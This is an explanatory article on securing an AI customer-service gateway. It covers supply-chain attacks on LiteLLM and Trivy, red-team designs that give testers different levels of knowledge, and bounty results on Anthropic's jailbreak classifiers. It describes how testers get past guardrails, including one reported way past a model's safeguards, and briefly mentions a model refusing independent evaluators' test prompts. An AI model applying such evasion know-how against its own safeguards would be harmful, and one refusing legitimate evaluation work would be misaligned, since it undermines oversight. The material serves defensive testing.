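| Trivy scan in LiteLLM's build system | Access to the passwords for publishing releases | A new version of Trivy | Two malicious releases in March 2026 | Fixed versions, separate build steps and short-lived passwords |
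| LiteLLM's platform for coding agents | Owner of the company's code repositories | Requests from whoever held the leaked master key | One malicious release in October 2026 | Frozen releases, suspended staff accounts and new credentials throughout |

Only the malicious releases of Trivy and LiteLLM are known to have put an attacker's code on users' machines. The CrowdStrike outage caused the largest measured harm, and it involved no attacker. When the retailer estimates the harm a feature might cause, it should therefore include harm from its own mistakes, which the attack surface metric leaves out.

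### Choices that would have limited the harm

LiteLLM could have shipped with custom code switched off by default, which would have protected customers who never wrote their own guardrails without their having to do anything. X41 D-Sec similarly recommended blocking the test page's web address in front of the gateway, but this protected only owners who read the advisory. Switching the feature off wouldn't have suited Microsoft or CrowdStrike, because most of their customers want a scanner that examines scripts and receives new detection rules. Shipping a feature switched off works best when only a minority of customers need it.

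Running the gateway without root would have given only partial protection. LiteLLM offers an image that does this, and Zenity Labs recommends it. An attacker who escaped the sandbox would then have had less control over the container. But the gateway's own account must be able to read the provider keys to use them, and one of the captured programs tried to steal those keys.

Running the custom code in a separate process, under an account with no credentials, would have protected the keys. LiteLLM already supports a version of this, described in its *Generic Guardrail API*, in which the gateway sends each message to a checking service that somebody else runs and waits for the result. According to LiteLLM, developers can register such a service for their own team, and an administrator approves or rejects it. As with the payments company's separate machine, an attacker who took over the service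 wouldn't find the gateway's keys there. Separation would also have helped CrowdStrike's customers, since Windows can survive the crash of an ordinary program. But software outside the kernel can monitor less of what happens on the computer, and an attacker can disable it more easily.

Releasing the rule in stages would have been the most useful change at CrowdStrike. If the company had sent it to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The retailer has only two gateway servers, but it can still load new rules on one and watch it for an hour before updating the other.

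Customers can wait a few days before installing a new version. All three malicious versions of LiteLLM were gone from PyPI within hours, so a company that waited three days would have avoided them. Aqua's commercial product escaped the Trivy attack partly because Aqua adds open-source releases to it late and after a review. Waiting works partly because other people install the software first and notice the problem. If everyone waited three days, some malicious releases would probably stay available for longer.

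Waiting also delays security fixes. The first probes reached Zenity Labs' decoys on the day LiteLLM's developers merged the new sandbox, a week before the stable release. The retailer could wait three days before installing ordinary updates. For an urgent fix, it could block the affected feature at once and upgrade after a quick test. LiteLLM plans to give some organisations fixes for its most severe flaws before publishing them. That would help those organisations, but anyone who receives a fix can work out the flaw by comparing the new code with the old, so the flaw won't stay secret for long if many companies have the fix.

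Removing a feature is sometimes easier than it sounds, because customers may need only part of it. The retailer's administrators want to test refund limits, which are just numbers. Their page could offer a box for the amount, a list of product categories and a button that runs the rule on last week's refunds. The server would then need to check that the amount is between, say, £0 and £200, which takes one line of code and no sandbox. An administrator who wants something more elaborate can send it through the normal process for code changes.

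### Features that never made the news

A list of incidents like these doesn't show how often new features cause them, because features that cause no trouble don't get an advisory. LiteLLM offers about 50 guardrail options, but the flaws in its custom code option don't mean that one in 50 is dangerous, because researchers did not examine all the options equally. Shriki's team looked for features that run a user's input, which is a sensible way to find flaws but not to measure how common they are.

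The record also omits flaws that nobody has found and break-ins that nobody has noticed, so it could understate the danger as easily as exaggerate it. The benefits of added features are even harder to see. CrowdStrike's rapid updates have presumably stopped many attacks, but a company that avoids a break-in rarely knows which rule prevented it.

Past incidents are therefore more useful for estimating L, the loss if an attacker gets in through a feature, than p, the chance that this happens in a year. They show that an attacker who controls a gateway can take every credential it holds, but they aren't enough to work out whether the chance of a break-in through the payments company's custom checks is above or below the break-even point of 0.8% a year.

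A company's own records avoid the selection problem but contain too few cases. If it has seen no break-ins over n feature-years (one feature in use for one year), the highest yearly rate that is still reasonably consistent with its experience, at the usual 95% level, is about

3 / n

A company that has run 20 optional features for two years without a break-in has 40 clean feature-years, which rules out only break-in rates above about 7.5% per feature per year. Lowering that limit to 0.8% would take 375 clean feature-years, or almost 19 years with the same 20 features. Both limits assume that the features are equally risky and that the company would have noticed a break-in.

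## Testing against an attacker who knows the design

The retailer can't wait 19 years to learn from its own records whether the gateway is secure, but it can pay people to attack it. Most of these tests produce a single success rate, which depends on both how good the guardrail is and how much the testers know about it. To separate these effects, the retailer can give the same task to three groups of testers who know different amounts about the guardrail.

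### Three groups with the same task

The no-knowledge group gets an account, the chat window and the published policy, as any shopper would. The partial-knowledge group also gets what a former contractor might remember, such as the architecture, the name of the classifier's supplier and a list of the checks. The full-knowledge group gets the rules, judge prompts, thresholds, weights and everything else except live credentials, plus a private copy of the gateway to practise on.

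Everything else should be the same across groups. The retailer assigns testers to groups at random, because otherwise the most skilled may all end up in one group. Each tester has eight hours, including any time spent on the private copy. Nobody who has seen the rules can join the no-knowledge group later.

The task is to obtain a refund on a dummy order that a person should have reviewed under the written policy. The refund database shows who succeeded. Success was harder to measure when Anthropic tested classifiers that block weapons information, because it had to judge whether an answer contained enough dangerous detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that the most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that gained marks because of their length.

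### A worked example

Suppose two companies each run this test with 40 testers per group. The figures are invented.

| Guardrail | What testers know | Successes out of 40 | Hours worked | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 2 (5%) | 312 | 156 |
| A | Part of the design | 4 (10%) | 304 | 76 |
| A | Everything | 6 (15%) | 290 | 48 |
| B | Nothing | 2 (5%) | 312 | 156 |
| B | Part of the design | 14 (35%) | 257 | 18 |
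| B | Everything | 26 (65%) | 180 | 7 |

To an ordinary shopper the two guardrails look equally strong. Full knowledge raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for A and by 60 for B. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a difference d between two success rates p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ testers, is

d ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For A this runs from −3 to 23 points, so secrecy may contribute nothing. For B it runs from 44 to 76 points. More exact methods for small counts move these limits by a few points but don't change either conclusion.

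B's protection depends on attackers not knowing its design. Testers with full knowledge of the design had a high success rate, and the whole interval for the gap between their rate and that of testers who knew less is far above zero. The gap alone isn't enough to judge a guardrail, because one that let 65% of testers through in every group would have no gap and still be bad.

The partial-knowledge group helps show which secrets matter. Half of B's gap appears once testers know the architecture and the supplier, which are hard to replace. If the gap had appeared only with full knowledge, the cause would more likely be thresholds or prompts. The company could then replace those and invite the same testers back. If the testers succeeded again within an hour or two, replacing the secrets after a leak wouldn't help much.

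Secrecy also seems to triple the work needed to get past A, from 48 hours per success to 156, though two successes are too few to be confident about that. The extra protection is useful as long as the company would find 48 hours acceptable without it.

A's three groups worked 906 hours, which would cost over £36,000 at £40 an hour. That is probably too much for the retailer. If it can afford only one group, it should choose the one with full knowledge of the design, because that group's result will still hold after a leak. It should also be careful about treating a small test as a pass. If three testers all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate all three would fail about 5% of the time, or (1 − 0.63)³.

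### Testing for reprogramming and entry

For these tests, every tester should know the full design from the start. A single successful attack is enough to fail the gateway, because an engineer can usually close the route permanently. Schulhoff, who founded the large prompt-injection contest HackAPrompt, contrasts this with evasion in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*: "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain."

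In the reprogramming test, the tester uses each write path on the retailer's list to try a harmless change to a live rule, such as raising the refund limit on a dummy product from £50 to £51. The tester records whether the change took effect and how soon an alert reached a person.

The tester should use the agent's permissions directly rather than try to persuade the agent to use them. Otherwise the gateway might pass only because the tester's wording failed to persuade the agent. The tester could also try to reinstall an old signed package and to disable the alert before making a change. The on-call staff shouldn't know the date of the test, but a manager should, so that someone can stop a real emergency response.

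The entry test has two parts. In the first, the tester sends data to every interface that accepts it and tries to make the gateway run code, reveal a file or contact an internal address. In the second, an engineer gives the tester control of the gateway's account on a test copy, as though the first part had succeeded, and the tester lists what that account can reach. The list also applies to break-ins through flaws that nobody has found yet. Dummy credentials that raise an alarm when used can show whether staff would notice a theft.

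Testers should attack the whole gateway as well as the classifier. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, an error made the surrounding software keep sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the output. Because of this error, one report at first looked like a complete success against the classifiers.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge | The 95% interval for the success rate lies wholly below 30%, and the gateway blocks at most 1% of ordinary messages | The interval lies wholly above 30%, or false alarms exceed 1% |
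| Reliance on secrecy | The interval for the gap lies wholly below 25 points | The interval lies wholly above 25 points |
| Reprogramming | Only the approved route changes a live rule, and every change alerts a person within five minutes | Another route works, or a change raises no alert in time |
| Entry from outside | No tester runs code, reads a protected file or reaches an internal address | Any tester does |
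| Entry with the gateway already lost | The tester reaches only what the gateway needs, and the payment provider's £2,000 daily cap holds | The tester reaches anything else, or exceeds the cap |

When attackers know the full design, the interval for their success rate against A is about 7% to 29%, so A passes if its false alarms are low enough. B fails because its interval is about 50% to 78%. If an interval includes the limit, the company needs more testers. Limits this loose make sense only because each successful attack costs £40 and the cap restricts the total loss. A company guarding weapons information would need far stricter limits.

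### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has published results from several large tests of its classifiers. In each, it offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

| Test | Effort | Top reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty on a prototype | 183 active testers, about 4,720 hours | $15,000 | No report answered all ten questions |
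| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $20,000 | Four people answered all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Bounty on the production system, published January 2026 | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | $35,000 | One high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak |

The testers in the first bounty knew the ten questions and the system's architecture. After a first submission, they learned which answers had passed but not the scores. They apparently didn't get the classifiers' weights or thresholds. In the public challenge, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

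In the third test, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), testers had access to the guarded model, earlier questions and the marking guides for those questions. By the retailer's definitions, all three tests gave testers partial knowledge at most. They don't show how the classifiers would perform against someone who had stolen the weights.

In the 2026 result, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation of classifiers, an almost fourfold drop in the rate. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably better, but one vulnerability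 is too little evidence to say by how much.

A bounty that produces no universal jailbreak is also weak evidence that the best attackers would fail. Cunningham and colleagues report that a bounty on an intermediate version of the system produced none, but that experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

False alarm rates also affect how these results compare. The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much easier to defend but too restrictive to sell. The 2026 system refused only 0.05% of it.

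Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak and that outside testing organisations had also failed to find one. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor case because weaker models could do the same things. The company then trained a classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests.

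The bounty looked for universal jailbreaks and Amazon found a narrow one, so the two results are consistent. SecurityWeek also reported that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak soon after the launch. The retailer can avoid such disputes by writing down what counts as a success before testing starts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the next version, Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of a scale the company is drafting with partners, so the statement does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

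### Whether guardrails deter anyone

Schulhoff thinks guardrails neither stop determined attackers nor discourage them. There are so many possible prompts that a guardrail that catches 99% of attacks still misses a huge number. In his team's live contests, people attacking guardrails sometimes took a bit longer but didn't give up. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic found that defences often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them than tests by the defences' developers suggest. He blames tests that reuse a fixed set of prompts written to attack other models. He also fears that guardrails make companies overconfident.

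Anthropic agrees that making a model fully robust is probably impossible, but argues that it is still worth making attacks take more time and skill. In the public challenge, the four people who got the model to answer all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each by Anthropic's estimate, and 50 on average. Getting the eighth answer after the seventh took at least three more hours. The answers also tended to contain less detail than an unguarded model would give. Anthropic expects that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice and respond.

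Contests are poor evidence for either side of the argument about deterrence. People enter them to break the guardrail, so they won't give up and try another website, as a fraudster might. The 33 hours are also the time it took to discover a method, not the time it would take to copy one.

The two sides are also partly discussing different jobs. Schulhoff himself says it is easier to stop a model from ever discussing weapons than to control an agent that should send emails in some cases and not in others. The retailer's agent has the harder job, since it should issue some refunds and refuse others. Its attackers also get better feedback, because a fraudster only has to see whether the £40 arrives. A would-be weapon maker can't easily tell whether an answer is correct, and in the public challenge the sixth question alone took at least 40 rounds of help from the grader.

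Schulhoff therefore seems right that a classifier alone won't protect refunds, while Anthropic has reasonable evidence that its classifiers make detailed weapons advice more expensive to extract. Whether either kind of guardrail makes real attackers give up is still open, and three kinds of data would help to settle it:

- **What people do after a refusal.** If most suspicious accounts stop and don't return under another name, the guardrail deters somebody.
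- **How long a working method lasts and how easily others can use it.** Anthropic's draft severity scale scores how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak separately from the effort needed to turn it into an attack. Several years of published scores would show whether the first discoverer's 33 hours protect anyone.
- **What jailbreaks sell for.** Anthropic watches black markets for signs that a universal jailbreak is worth more than its bounty, whose top reward in 2025 came to $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. A high price would suggest that guardrails keep jailbreaks scarce, and a price near zero would support Schulhoff.

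The retailer could test this more directly in its own shop by running the classifier on a random half of customer accounts for three months, keeping the fixed refund rules and the daily cap for everyone, and comparing the two halves' losses to fraud. If the losses barely differ, the classifier isn't worth its false alarms. Fraudsters with several accounts might switch to those without the classifier, which would exaggerate its benefit, so the retailer should assign linked accounts to the same half. Nobody could responsibly run this experiment with weapons information.

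### Giving outsiders full access

Outside testers can't do much with an ordinary account. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. The retailer's gateway could also obstruct testers by suspending their accounts after a few odd messages. The retailer should exempt testers' accounts from suspension but record when the gateway would have suspended them, since that shows how long a real attacker would have had before being suspended.

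Government testers have had better access. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre's own figures would be better evidence than the company's account. Anthropic has also promised government partners early access to major new models and their safeguards, with its staff available during the tests.

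Testers can learn more if they can compare a model with a less restricted version. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has such a version, called Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic invites organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A tester with both could see which answers the safeguards change.

The retailer's confidentiality agreement should cover the rules and leave the testers free to publish the results, including how many attempts succeeded in each group. The retailer could delay publication for up to 90 days to fix a flaw, but shouldn't be able to block it. The testers should check that the fingerprint of their copy matches the package on the live gateway. Otherwise they might spend a week attacking a stricter version than the one shoppers use.

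### When to test again

Anthropic says it will reassess its safeguards at least once a year. It also reassesses them before releasing a substantially different model, putting a model into a new kind of product, or offering a new form of access such as fine-tuning. If something changes that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards, a named officer must investigate and act within 30 days. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless research. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful content.

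The retailer can choose its tests according to what has changed. After every rule change, the build server should replay saved attacks and a few thousand ordinary messages, which takes minutes. The replay only confirms that old attacks still fail, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on synthetic tests alone can end up with a system tuned to those tests. A new classifier, supplier or judge prompt therefore needs a new round of testing, in which people who know the full design try to evade the guardrail.

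A new tool for the agent, or any feature that accepts data, needs an entry test. If it can write files, it also needs a reprogramming test. Changes to logins, approvals or the build server need a reprogramming test even if every rule stays the same. LiteLLM's October attack came the same week the company relaxed its approval rule.

If the rules leak, the retailer doesn't need a new evasion test as long as the current version has already passed one by testers who knew the full design. If it hasn't, the retailer should start that test the same day and send every refund to a human until it has the results.
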